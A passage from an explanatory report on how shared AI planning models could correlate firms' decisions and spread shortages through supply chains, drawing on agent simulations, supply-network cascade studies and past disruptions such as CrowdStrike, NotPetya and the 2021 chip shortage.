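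The experimenters could test premise 3 directly by planting a fault, such as removing a public holiday from the calendar the model reads. They could then measure how much of the resulting error reached the canneries with an optimiser, a spending limit or a human approver in place. Recruiting enough experienced buyers would be the most expensive part. The experiment would need them as approvers and as a comparison group that orders without AI. Without that group, it would measure ρ for AI planners but not how much correlation AI adds.

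## When every firm picks the same supplier or carrier

When many grocers choose the same cannery, they can overload it even if none of them has made a mistake. An optimiser, a spending limit or a buyer who approves each order probably wouldn't prevent this, because each grocer's choice looks sensible by itself.

The classic version of the problem is the El Farol bar, which is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. If everyone predicts attendance the same way, a forecast of a quiet night sends them all to the bar and turns out wrong. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes a simplified version in which identical prediction strategies lead either to repeating cycles or to poorly used capacity. According to the theory reviewed in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), crowds spread out when people choose in different ways, and making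 each person more sophisticated does not replace that variety.

### One day in a simulated freight market

In the most detailed test, a freight simulation by Ezaki and colleagues, fifty AI agents hire transport from twenty carriers every day for thirty days. The researchers told ten agents to put cost first, ten to put reliability first, ten to favour large carriers, ten to favour expertise on the route, and ten to weigh everything evenly. Most runs used GPT-5.4 mini, and others used Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash.

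Each agent has one load a day, weighing 5 to 30 tons. The average is 16 tons, so the market has about 800 tons to move. Together, the carriers can move 1,040 tons, but each can take only 27 to 70 tons.

On the first morning, an agent with a 15-ton load reads a list of each carrier's price, customer rating, size and specialty score. It ranks carrier 18 first, citing a low price, a high rating and enough capacity, and ranks carriers 16 and 19 second and third. At least 33 of the other 49 agents also rank carrier 18 first.

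Thirty-four average loads weigh 544 tons, so if carrier 18 can take 64 tons, it fills up after about four loads. The platform then offers the other thirty loads to their agents' second choices and, if those are full, to their third choices. A load stays behind if all three of its carriers are full. If all 34 agents had named the same three carriers, and each carrier had room for four loads, 22 loads would have stayed behind.

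At the end of the day, each carrier adjusts its price by

10% × (tons requested ÷ capacity − 1).

Carrier 18 received requests for 8.5 times its capacity, so its price rose by 75%. The next morning, many agents chose another carrier. On average, the most popular carrier on day one received only 23% of first choices on day two.

### How the market corrected itself

The three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on day one, averaged over five runs. Their share of recent requests fell during the first week and settled at 42%, compared with 18% when agents chose at random. Carriers that started with no customer ratings got work because the favourites were full or expensive. This weakens the earlier worry that shared models would deprive new suppliers of orders, at least where the favourite can't expand.

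This correction raised the average price shippers paid from 0.53 to 0.96 per ton and unit of distance. Shippers' surplus, which is the value of deliveries minus their price and a penalty for loads left behind, fell by half.

Prices mattered less than one might expect. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond at a fifth of the normal speed, the favourite carrier still had 41% of first choices on day two, but by day thirty its share was about the same as with normal price changes. Full carriers turned loads away whatever they charged, and this was enough to spread demand eventually.

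The initial rush also varied a lot. The highest figure, 76% of requests, comes from one set of carriers. In the five main runs, each with a new set, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the fifty first choices. Agents probably converge most when one carrier is clearly the best value.

### Showing spare capacity and mixing vendors

Ezaki and colleagues then changed what the agents could see or which models they used. The table gives the share of recent requests that went to the three most popular carriers at the end of the month.

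| Market | Share of top three carriers |
|---|---|
| GPT agents, no change | 46% |
| GPT agents that see carriers' remaining capacity | 29% |
| GPT, Claude and Gemini agents in near-equal numbers | 41% |
| GPT agents that see how popular each carrier is | about 44% |
| GPT agents that see carriers in a fixed order | about 42% |
| Gemini agents only | 51% |
| Claude agents only | 25–31% |

(The first row averages ten runs, which is why it differs from the 42% above.)

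Of the four changes to the GPT market, only showing remaining capacity had a clearly detectable effect. The platform updated the figures during the day, so agents choosing later could see that carrier 18 was full and pick another. Shippers' surplus rose from 0.19 to 0.41, mostly because very few loads were left behind. This fits Baek and colleagues' conclusion that firms need to know how much competition they face.

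The remedy depends on agents choosing one after another. If fifty agents read the list in the same second, they would all see that carrier 18 was empty. Information that reaches everyone at once can even cause crowding. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), researchers added a warning to a daily traffic broadcast, and most of the AI agents then crowded onto one road, even though they would have gained by switching. A platform that reserved capacity as soon as it confirmed each booking could avoid some of this crowding.

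Mixing vendors did little to reduce concentration, probably because all three vendors' models favoured the same carrier on day one. The test had only five runs, so it could have missed a modest benefit. A market in which every agent used Claude ended up less concentrated than the mixed one. The Claude agents had also mostly chosen carrier 18 on the first day, and Ezaki and colleagues don't establish why they spread out more afterwards. How much firms converge may depend more on which model they share than on how many models they use.

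Concentration also depended on how many carriers each agent saw. When each GPT agent saw a random selection of up to ten carriers, the top three ended with 26–31% of requests. Their share rose to 40% with fifteen carriers on the list and 43% with all twenty. The share followed a similar pattern with Gemini agents but stayed flat with Claude agents. Much of the rise is arithmetic, since any given carrier appears on only 15% of lists that show three of the twenty carriers. Shippers with shorter lists also had a higher surplus.

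### How much of this is due to AI?

Shippers can converge on the same carriers without using language models. Ezaki and colleagues also ran the market with a simple formula that scored carriers on price, rating, capacity and specialty. Every shipper used the same weights, so when they all saw the full list, they chose the same three carriers. Only 23% of loads got a carrier, about as many as three carriers can handle. In the markets run by AI agents, around 90% did.

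If freight firms already used one common scoring formula, replacing it with AI agents could therefore reduce crowding. But this formula is an extreme comparison because it ignores the shippers' different priorities. Real firms would set their own weights, and many have long-standing contracts with particular carriers. The simulation also has no human buyers, so it can't show how much AI adds to the convergence already present among them.

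The AI agents were also unusually alike. All fifty used the same prompt template and differed only in their load, their stated priority and, later, their recent shipments. Ezaki and colleagues call the first day's convergence an upper bound for this reason. Their test of mixing vendors changed only the model, so it is weak evidence about firms that build their systems independently.

Other simplifications make the market more forgiving than a real one. Demand is steady, and total capacity exceeds it by 30%. Carriers can't go bankrupt, and an unreliable carrier delivers as well as a reliable one. The simulation is good evidence that similar agents can rush to the same carrier, but its percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts for real freight.

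### When it pays to be different

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 AI models with 301 people on twelve open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward if their answer differed from that of another participant of the same kind, human or AI. The table shows how often two answers matched.

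| Pair | Any valid answer | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 9% |

The models understood the task, and their written reasoning often mentioned the need for an obscure answer, but two copies may settle on the same one. Copies of Gemma 3 27B still matched 93% of the time, compared with 11% for DeepSeek-R1. Models that reason step by step generally did better, so newer models may have less of this problem.

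Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, didn't significantly reduce matching. Ballestero and colleagues had more success with a simpler method, in which each model listed up to 100 answers and then picked one at random. Matches fell to 12% between copies of the same model and 4% between different models. A grocer's agent could similarly list several acceptable canneries and choose one at random, though the grocer would sometimes get a slightly worse deal.

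Using different models helped much more here than in the freight market. One likely reason is that no city is a better answer than another, so models match only if they share tendencies, and models from different companies share fewer of them. In the freight market, carrier 18 was a good choice, and any competent model could identify it from the list. Using models from different companies should therefore spread orders most when suppliers are nearly equal, and least when one is clearly better.

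### When a model update moves orders

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI agents shop in a mock online store with eight products in each category. The agents often concentrated on one or two products and ignored others, even when the researchers shuffled the products' positions. Unlike the freight agents, shopping agents that used models from different companies often favoured different products. A later poster by the same team includes newer models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and still lists concentration on a few sellers as a risk.

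During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished version and withdrew the preview. When the researchers repeated some of the tests with the same products and prices, the most popular brands of office lamp and toilet paper changed, and some products lost about 25 percentage points of market share. The old version tended to avoid products in the top row of the page, while the new one favoured them.

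Nothing in the store had changed, so a seller would have had no warning. When Google withdrew the preview model, every shopper whose agent ran on it would have had to switch to another. If planning agents behave the same way, an update could redirect many firms' orders within a day, though no study appears to have observed this in a live supply chain.

Even a much smaller shift could cause shortages. Suppose ten canneries each ship 5,000 of the fifty grocers' 50,000 pallets a week and could ship 5,250. All the grocers use one model, and an update moves 5% of all orders, or 2,500 pallets, from cannery A to cannery B. Cannery B now has orders for 7,500 pallets and can't fill 2,250 of them, while cannery A has unused capacity for 2,750. The canneries together could still supply everyone, but too many of the orders went to cannery B. If only twenty of the grocers used the model, cannery B would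 be 750 pallets short.

An improved model can cause a shock too. Long and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs in their simulated supply chain by 70%, which implies that the two models ordered very differently. Suppose that with a better model, each grocer needs only four weeks' stock instead of five, so it can skip one week's order. If all fifty grocers switch in the same week, the canneries receive almost no orders that week, even though each grocer's new plan is better than its old one.

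Firms could reduce such shocks by switching versions at different times, but only if the old version stays available. Keeping the same version doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. When Allouah and colleagues repeated their tests after about two months, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change, but Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row more strongly. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) lists the risks of many agents updating at once as an open question.

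### Negotiated prices

In the freight market, price helps spread demand, but a fixed formula sets that price. Many supply contracts are negotiated instead, and AI agents may eventually negotiate for both sides.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. When both sides used the same model, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gains from the deal with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. When the strongest models from different companies faced each other, swapping their roles changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points. As a seller, the strongest Qwen model got 27% of the gains, while Google's strongest got 48%.

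A cannery whose agent concedes too much would therefore look cheap to every grocer. The grocers might all choose it, even if its costs were no lower than its rivals' and it had no more spare capacity. An update to the agent's software could then change which cannery looked cheapest. Liang and Xu didn't test either possibility, because each of their negotiations had only one buyer and one seller.

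The choice of vendor also mattered less than the instructions. Each side's stated cost of delay accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. A software company could make its customers' agents bargain alike by giving them all the same instructions, but a firm could also set its own instructions. Liang and Xu left out the approval rules and cost checks that firms normally use, so real contracts would probably vary less.

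### When the correction comes too late

Refusals spread demand in the freight market because they were immediate. A full carrier turned a load away, and the platform offered it to another carrier the same day. But a cannery might accept every order and discover weeks later that it can't fill them all. By then, the grocers may not have time to find another supplier before their shelves empty. If changing canneries takes two weeks, the 2,250-pallet shortfall after the update grows to 4,500 pallets.

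Prices fixed by annual contracts wouldn't relieve crowding, and prices that change daily can't undo the first day's crowding, which matters more for fresh food than for tinned tomatoes. If many similar agents respond to the same price rise at once, they may all move to the next supplier and overload it. In the freight simulation, crowding declined steadily without such swings, perhaps because the shippers had five different priorities.

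Low spare capacity makes the problem worse. The canneries in the example can ship 52,500 pallets a week, and the grocers need 50,000. If there is no other stock to draw on, each unused pallet of capacity beyond the first 2,500 leaves the grocers one more pallet short. In the freight market, carriers could leave nearly a quarter of their capacity idle and still move every load.

The correction may also have to start again after each disruption. The freight agents faced steady demand for a month, which gave them time to spread out. A model update, a port closure or a new season could create a new favourite, and agents might rush to it as they did on day one. If that happened more often than about once a week, the market would be at its most crowded much of the time. Past prices and delivery records might soften later rushes, but Ezaki and colleagues didn't test this. They could test it by changing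 the model or closing a carrier halfway through the month and measuring how long the remaining carriers took to absorb the orders.

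## How simultaneous failures spread from firm to firm

Premise 4 is that stocks, spare capacity and substitutes cannot absorb shared errors. Simultaneous failures make substitutes especially unreliable, because a firm's backup supplier may stop supplying it in the same week as its main one.

### Essential inputs and replaceable suppliers

An input is essential if a firm cannot produce without it. For *In and out of lockdown* (2021), Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues had industry analysts judge whether each of 55 industries could keep producing if one of its inputs were missing for two months. Steelmakers need iron and energy, but they can produce without the restaurant meals they buy for staff and clients. The distinction makes a large difference in simulations. When Pichler and colleagues applied severe shocks and treated every input as essential, their model economy collapsed almost completely.

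A supplier is replaceable if its customers can get the same input elsewhere. This depends partly on how many of its competitors are still working, as a study of Ecuador shows. Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, used tax records from 2015 to map 3.4 million trading links between 86,385 firms. They then simulated what would happen if some of the firms stopped. The simulation takes its list of essential inputs from the analysts' ratings and uses a simple rule for replaceability:

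effective market share = supplier's normal sales ÷ what its industry still produces.

If a cannery buys all its tinplate from one mill and that mill stops, the cannery loses this fraction of its tinplate, up to a maximum of 100%. Suppose there are ten equal mills:

| Mills that stop | Tinplate lost by a cannery whose only mill has stopped |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 9 | 100% |

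Most of the damage comes from the last few failures, but the rule understates the damage from the earlier ones. When five mills stop, the other five would have to raise their output by 80% to limit the cannery's loss to 20%, and few factories have that much spare capacity.

### When two failures cost more than their sum

Fialkowski and colleagues measure damage with the economic systemic risk index. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* introduced it in 2021 as the share of the whole network's output lost when a firm temporarily fails. For several firms that fail together, they also calculate an amplification factor:

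amplification factor = joint damage ÷ sum of the separate damages.

In a small example, two suppliers sell to one manufacturer, which sells to three other firms. If either supplier stops, the manufacturer's output falls by half and its customers' output by a quarter. Including the supplier's own lost output, the network loses 40% of its total. If both suppliers stop, the manufacturer has no inputs, so it and its customers stop too, and the network loses all its output. The amplification factor is the loss when both suppliers stop together divided by the sum of the losses when each stops alone, or 100 ÷ (40 + 40) = 1.25.

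A factor of 1 means the damages add up. The factor can also be below 1, because two failures may harm the same customer. If a cannery loses half its tinplate and half its tomatoes, it can still fill half its usual number of tins, so the second shortage does no further damage.

For the most extreme pair of firms in Ecuador, the simulated damage from a joint failure was 257 times the combined damage from separate failures. Both firms repair metal products, one with 94.3% of the market and the other with 2.4%. Their separate failures reduce national output by a total of 0.36%, but their joint failure reduces it by 94%. The small firm supplies an essential service to a customer on which much of the economy depends. The simulation treats the small firm as easy to replace if it stops alone, but if the large firm stops too, the small firm's effective market share rises to 73.7%, and its customer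 shuts down, followed by most of the economy.

The figure of 94% is hard to believe. In the same simulation, any one of 64 firms could cut national output by more than 80% if it alone stopped operating, and real economies do not seem that fragile. The simulation leaves out inventories, price changes, imports and the search for new suppliers. Fialkowski and colleagues say that the largest cascades might take months to unfold, in which case their results are an upper bound. They expect some amplification to remain in a more realistic simulation, since substitutes can still run out.

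Strong amplification was also very rare. In a random sample of two million pairs, 0.14% had an amplification factor above four, and nearly all of those did little total damage. None of the sampled pairs that reduced output by at least 1% had a factor above two. Across all pairs, amplification raised the average damage by only 0.71%.

To find the dangerous pairs, the researchers stopped random groups of 100 or 500 firms and kept the groups whose combined failure did at least three times as much damage as the firms' separate failures added together. They then removed firms from these groups one at a time to see which ones mattered. They found 28 pairs, out of more than 3.6 billion possible, that could each eliminate more than 90% of output. Only 130 of the 100,000 groups of 500 firms met the threefold threshold, so even a large simultaneous failure usually causes little amplification if it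 hits firms at random.

Firm size is a poor guide to how much damage two firms do when they fail together. In the part of the network built around Ecuador's seafood industry, two cargo handlers reduced output by 6.5% and 0.2% when they failed separately, but by 35% when they failed together. The two largest cargo handlers reduced output by only 6.7% when they failed together, slightly less than the sum of their separate effects.

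### Hurricanes, blizzards and an earthquake

Natural disasters show how far failures spread in real supply chains. *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) studies 41 American disasters from 1978 to 2013 that each did more than $1 billion of damage. The paper can identify who supplied whom because listed companies in the United States must name any customer that accounts for over 10% of their sales. It compares sales growth at firms that had a supplier in a disaster area with sales growth at firms that did not. It leaves out customers based within 300 miles of their suppliers because the same disaster might have damaged those customers directly.

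When a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, although the supplier accounted for only about 2.5% of their costs. The customers' sales did not rise above normal afterwards, which suggests that they never recovered the lost sales. For every dollar of sales that suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40. Sales growth also fell by 3.8 points at the customers' other suppliers, which the disaster had not hit.

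The effect depended heavily on whether customers could replace the supplier. Customers' growth fell by 4 to 5 points when the supplier's industry made specialised goods. When the industry made more standard goods, growth fell by 0.2 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Barrot and Sauvagnat found no increase in harm to customers when a disaster hit a large part of their supplier's industry, using thresholds of 10%, 30% and 50% of the industry. This result fits less well with the Ecuador study, because customers should suffer more in such cases if the loss of substitutes amplifies damage. The reason may be that most of the damage came from specialised suppliers, which customers could not have replaced anyway. There were also few chances to observe an industry-wide failure, since the typical disaster affected firms with only 8% of their industry's sales.

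The Japanese earthquake of 2011 allowed a broader test. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used a credit agency's records on some 750,000 firms and their trading partners. After excluding every firm based in the four worst-hit prefectures, they compared firms that traded with the disaster area, directly or through others, with firms at least five links away from it. The table shows how much lower the first group's sales growth was in the following year, in percentage points.

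| Links from a firm in the disaster area | Customers | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Some of these firms may have had their own plants in the disaster area. Among firms with a single plant, the effect at one link was smaller, 2.3 points for both customers and suppliers.

The four prefectures hit by the disaster produce only 4.6% of Japan's output. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster lowered national growth by 0.47 percentage points, but would have lowered it by only 0.21 points if firms in the disaster area had not traded with firms elsewhere. Trade between these firms therefore more than doubled the estimated damage. The initial fall was much sharper than these annual figures show, with Japan's industrial production dropping by 13.4% in April 2011.

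Japan lost only about half a point of growth, even though more than 20,000 of the firms in the records were in the disaster area. In the simulation of Ecuador, two metal-repair firms could bring down almost the whole economy. The comparison isn't exact, because most firms in Japan's disaster area kept operating and their sales growth fell by only 3.3 points on average. But it suggests that real supply chains have defences that the simulation lacks. The Japanese case also shows that disruptions can spread even when most of the firms at the centre keep operating.

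### When every supplier is slightly short

A bad forecast seldom stops a firm completely. If ten tinplate mills used the same AI model, an error would more likely lead them all to make 10% too little for several weeks. Canneries with two weeks' stock of tinplate could keep running for two weeks if the mills stopped completely, but they could cover a 10% shortfall for twenty weeks. By then the mills would probably have noticed the error.

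Evidence from the pandemic suggests that holding stocks helps. *Supply Shocks in Supply Chains* (Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean, 2022) studied French firms exposed to China's lockdown in early 2020. Between February and June, their domestic sales fell by 5.5% relative to those of similar firms that were not exposed. Firms with large inventories coped better, but buying inputs from several countries did not seem to help.

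Unlike an earthquake, a shared planning error can also reduce the stocks that firms would have relied on before the shortage begins. If the canneries use the same AI model as the mills, a mistaken forecast of weak demand might lead them to run down their tinplate just as the mills cut production. The bullwhip effect can also turn a partial error into a complete stop, as in the opening example, where the cannery made nothing in the third week.

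The Ecuador simulation is a poor guide to shortages of this kind because its rule lets a mill's customers turn to competitors even when they are short too. If all ten mills are 10% short, each has an effective market share of 10 ÷ 90, or 11%. Under the rule, a cannery loses 11% of the missing 10%, which is about 1% of its tinplate. But if stocks and spare capacity have run out, the canneries as a group must lose the full 10%. The simulation therefore isn't an upper bound on the losses from a small error that every supplier shares.

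Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, offer a theory that fits this case better. In their model, each firm needs several essential inputs and has several possible suppliers of each. Every supply relationship works with probability x, and a firm can produce only if it has at least one working supplier for each input. These suppliers must meet the same condition, and so on up the chain. If firms need two inputs and have two possible suppliers of each, the share of firms that can produce, r, satisfies

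r = (1 − (1 − xr)²)²

in a very long chain. Shorter chains can be worked out one stage at a time, starting from basic inputs that are always available.

| Chance that each relationship works | Firms producing, three-stage chain | Firms producing, very long chain |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 91% | 86% |
| 84% | 90% | 0% |

The long chain barely changes when reliability falls from 95% to 90%, but it collapses between 85% and 84%. An AI model that made every supplier slightly less reliable could cause such a collapse. Elliott and colleagues also show that firms pursuing their own profits can end up close to the point of collapse, whereas a planner who cared about total welfare would keep away from it.

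The three-stage chain has no such cliff, so tinned tomatoes should be at less risk than products with many specialised parts made in many stages, such as aircraft. The theory leaves out inventory, so it applies best to disruptions that last long enough to use it up.

In the Ecuador simulation, only input shortages amplify a disruption. When a firm buys less, its suppliers' output falls in proportion to the sales they lose. Fifty grocers that order too little would therefore hurt their canneries without setting off a cascade like the one the metal-repair firms caused. Mistakes by canneries, tinplate mills and carriers are more dangerous because they leave other firms without something they need.

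### Firms that share a model are not a random sample

The average increase of 0.71% is a poor guide to what happens when one vendor's AI planning product fails, because it comes from random pairs of firms across the whole Ecuadorian economy, and these pairs seldom contain two competitors. Software companies often design planning products for a particular industry, so a vendor's customers may include many direct competitors, which would normally replace one another if one failed.

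The most harmful pairs of firms give some support to this worry. Fialkowski and colleagues examined 32 pairs whose joint failure would cut national output by more than half. In 17 pairs, the firms were in different industries, and their failures combined because both disrupted a third group of firms. In one case, a maker of steam boilers and a maker of soft drinks together disabled much of the soft-drinks industry. The other 15 pairs appear to be competitors, far more than chance would produce in an economy with so many industries.

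The risk from a shared model depends less on how many firms use it than on their combined share of the capacity to make each essential input. If its users hold a tenth of that capacity, a failure of the model would leave most substitutes available, but very few would remain if they hold nine tenths. Many groups of competitors pose less risk because they have small market shares, sell inputs that customers can do without for a while, or face rivals that use other software.

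Researchers could test this with the existing simulation. They would compare random groups of firms with groups of the same size from a single industry, and then with the actual customers of a planning-software vendor. They would also need to cut each firm's output by 5% or 10% instead of stopping it, add inventories, and correct the rule that lets customers turn to suppliers with nothing to spare. The code is public, but the Ecuadorian tax records are not, and a vendor would have to disclose which firms use its software and which AI model the software uses.

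## Food, chemicals and logistics: what past shocks show

Past shocks show how far stocks, manual workarounds and other defences can protect a supply chain. The simulations mostly leave these defences out. In most of the events below, something that many firms relied on stopped working, and everyone knew at once. None was a shared AI forecasting error. These events are fairly good evidence of how long a sector can cope, but poor evidence of how quickly firms would notice a wrong forecast that looked normal.

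| Event | What the firms shared | How long it lasted | Form of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Yonder attack, November 2024 | Planning and warehouse software | Days or longer | Shared system unavailable |
| UNFI attack, June 2025 | One food distributor | Weeks | Cascade |
| Texas freeze, February 2021 | Power, gas and weather | Days without power, weeks to restart plants | Common cause, then cascade |
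| UK carbon dioxide shortage, September 2021 | Two plants and the price of gas | About a week | Convergent choice, then cascade |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | An accounting program and office networks | About ten days at Maersk | Common cause |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | A security program | Hours to about a week | Common cause |
| Chip orders, 2020–22 | Beliefs about demand, then fear of shortage | About two years | Same wrong answer, then convergent choice |
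| Withdrawal of two AI models, June 2026 | The models | 19 days | Shared model unavailable |

### Food: a software company and a distributor

On November 21, 2024, a ransomware attack disrupted the servers Blue Yonder uses to host its planning and warehouse software for some customers. The company has more than 3,000 customers, including Tesco, Sainsbury's, Asda and Morrisons, according to ITPro's *Blue Yonder ransomware attack disrupts grocery, retail, and hospitality firms*. Only a few publicly reported problems. TechInformed named Starbucks, Morrisons and Sainsbury's, and said Starbucks managers recorded working hours with pen and paper while their cafés stayed open.

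Morrisons was the worst affected. It lost its warehouse systems for fresh food and produce and switched to backups, but its systems for frozen and ambient food (food that keeps at room temperature) kept working, a spokesperson told Logistics Matters (*Blue Yonder responds to ransomware attack*, 2024). Morrisons warned the convenience shops and wholesale customers it supplies that availability of some products might fall to 60%, according to Warehouse Automation's *Blue Yonder Ransomware Attack Disrupts UK Supply Chains*. Suppliers also reported cancelled orders for both ambient and chilled goods. The attack therefore harmed businesses both downstream and upstream of Morrisons, as small shops received less food and manufacturers lost sales. There seems to be no published total for the attack's cost.

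Asda and Waitrose, which are also Blue Yonder customers, reported no effect from the attack. This is probably because it reached only the servers Blue Yonder ran itself, so firms running the same software elsewhere could carry on. A flaw in the software, or in a model inside it, would have affected them too.

Shoppers could also go elsewhere. Morrisons sells a little under 9% of Britain's groceries. If it had lost 40% of its sales, much more than it did lose, its rivals could have made up the difference by selling about 4% more. Tesco, Sainsbury's, Asda and Morrisons together sell about 65%. If all four had lost 40% of their sales in the same week, the remaining shops would have needed to sell 74% more, which they could not have done.

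The cyberattack on United Natural Foods (UNFI), the main distributor for the American grocer Whole Foods, hit a single firm on which many shops depended. UNFI detected the intrusion on June 5, 2025 and shut down its entire network the next day (Food Trade News, *Cyberattack Hit Could Cost As Much As $425 Million At UNFI*, 2025). United Natural Foods (2025) acknowledged in a stock-market filing that taking systems offline had temporarily affected its ability to fill orders. The Community Food Co-op in Bellingham, Washington, which bought mainly from UNFI, warned customers that some shelves might look bare.

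United Natural Foods (UNFI) estimated that a cyberattack in June cost it $350–400 million in sales and, before most of the insurance money arrived, $50–60 million in net income (Security Affairs, *United Natural Foods Expects $400M revenue impact from June cyber attack*). UNFI sells about $87 million of goods a day, so it lost a little over four days' sales. If the whole loss fell within four weeks, it shipped about 15% less than usual over that time. Its chief executive expected most of the damage to fall within one quarter and said some distribution centres were recovering faster than others (Modern Distribution Management, *UNFI Says Cyberattack Cost is up to $400M in Sales*).

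A serious loss for a firm can be only a nuisance for its customers. A cyberattack on the British retailer M&S around Easter 2025 stopped its online orders and emptied some of its shelves, and Fortune (2025) put the expected cost at £300 million, but most M&S customers could shop elsewhere. The Co-op, which was attacked in the same weeks, had to prioritise its shops on remote Scottish islands because some communities there had no other large grocer.

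### Chemicals: plants that are slow to restart

The Texas freeze came closest to stopping a whole industry at once. The state's grid operator ordered power cuts from February 15 to 17, 2021, while gas wells and pipelines froze and chemical plants along the Gulf coast shut down. By industry estimates, about three quarters of American capacity to make ethylene, the raw material for many plastics, was shut down at the peak.

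The power came back within days, but many plants took weeks to restart. They normally run continuously, and after a sudden stop, engineers have to clear and inspect the pipes first. Many producers declared force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a supplier from delivering. Buyers relied on stocks that the previous autumn's hurricanes had already reduced, and prices of common plastics rose to record highs. In March, Toyota cut production at some North American factories because it lacked petrochemicals. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the storm cost Texas $80–130 billion, but that figure also covers homes and other industries.

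A buyer whose two plastics suppliers were both on the Gulf coast had no backup when frozen pipes shut plants there. A bad forecast wouldn't cause that physical damage, but slow restarts would also matter in a planning failure. If a shared forecast of weak demand led several producers to idle their plants, they could not resume deliveries in the same week they discovered the mistake.

Britain's carbon dioxide shortage began in September 2021, when CF Industries responded to soaring natural gas prices by stopping its two British fertiliser plants. Much of the carbon dioxide that food companies use is a by-product of making ammonia for fertiliser, and the two plants supplied around 60% of the country's commercial carbon dioxide. Slaughterhouses use it to stun pigs and poultry, and packers use it to keep meat fresh. Meat processors reported having five to fifteen days' supply.

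Within a week, the government had agreed to pay some of one plant's running costs for three weeks, which ministers thought might cost tens of millions of pounds. Ministers also warned that food companies would have to pay about £1,000 a tonne for carbon dioxide, up from £200. Imports were a weak substitute because producers on the Continent faced the same gas prices. The Norwegian company Yara, for example, announced in the same week that it would cut about 40% of its European ammonia production. Stopping production was sensible for each producer, and food companies could run short even if every forecast of fertiliser sales was right.

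A similar shortage occurred in the summer of 2018, when several European ammonia plants closed for maintenance at the same time. Farmers buy little fertiliser in summer, so that is the cheapest time for each plant to close. Brewers and soft-drink makers ran short of carbon dioxide during a heatwave and a football World Cup. If fertiliser companies used the same AI model to schedule maintenance, it could easily recommend the same weeks to all of them.

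### Logistics: two bad updates

Attackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used for their taxes. On June 27, 2017, the malware spread through the networks of international companies that did business there, including the shipping line Maersk, the courier TNT Express, the food company Mondelez and the drug maker Merck. The White House later estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

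Maersk carried nearly a fifth of the world's container freight at the time. Its chairman said the following January that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, and that volumes had meanwhile fallen by only 20% because people did the work by hand. The company put its losses at $250–300 million. Its ships could still sail, most rival lines were working normally, and its staff knew how to take a booking by phone. A freight firm that had left its bookings to AI agents for several years might not have enough people who could take them by hand.

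The CrowdStrike failure is a closer parallel to a faulty model update. On July 19, 2024, the security company sent its customers an update that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Microsoft. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but it included many at airlines, banks and hospitals. Technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time.

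Some customers had stayed on an older version of the program to avoid untested changes. The update reached them anyway because it changed a data file the program reads rather than the program itself. A grocer that keeps an old AI model as a precaution could have the same problem if its software vendor changed the prompt template or a data feed for every customer at once.

FedEx and UPS warned of delays, but most freight firms recovered quickly. Most American airlines were also close to normal within a few days. The exception was Delta, which cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at $500 million. Delta's trouble was partly with planning, because the program that matches crews to flights could not keep up with the number of changes after the computers came back. The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4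 billion.

### Chips: when people make the same mistake

In the spring of 2020, carmakers expected a long slump and cut their orders for computer chips. Car sales recovered within months, but by then chip factories had committed their capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics. Making a chip takes about three months, and building a factory takes years. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage reduced carmakers' production by 7.7 million vehicles and their sales by $210 billion in 2021.

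This event resembles premise 2 more than any other here. Many planners read the same alarming news and made the same reasonable mistake in the same weeks, and they realized it only after the capacity had gone to someone else.

Fear of shortage then distorted orders further. In 2021, chip suppliers complained that customers were ordering more than they needed, or placing the same order with several suppliers and planning to cancel the extras. Rationing chips in proportion to orders tempts buyers to do this. For example, if fifty buyers each need 100 chips but the factories can make only 4,500, each buyer gets 90 when everyone orders honestly. A buyer that orders 112 while the others stay honest gets all the chips it needs, and each of the others loses a fraction of a chip. If all fifty order 112, each still gets 90, but orders now total 5,600 chips when the true need is 5,000.

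How much of this happened is uncertain. A US Commerce Department survey published in January 2022 found that the median chip buyer held less than five days' stock, down from 40 days in 2019. This is evidence against large-scale hoarding by those buyers, although duplicate orders don't add to stock until suppliers deliver. Later in 2022, demand for phones and computers fell, unsold chips piled up, and memory chip prices dropped steeply.

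AI agents could reduce over-ordering during shortages or make it worse. An agent that doesn't overreact to rumours would inflate its orders less than a frightened buyer. But if it is instructed to avoid running out, inflating its orders is the sensible response to rationing.

### Nineteen days without two AI models

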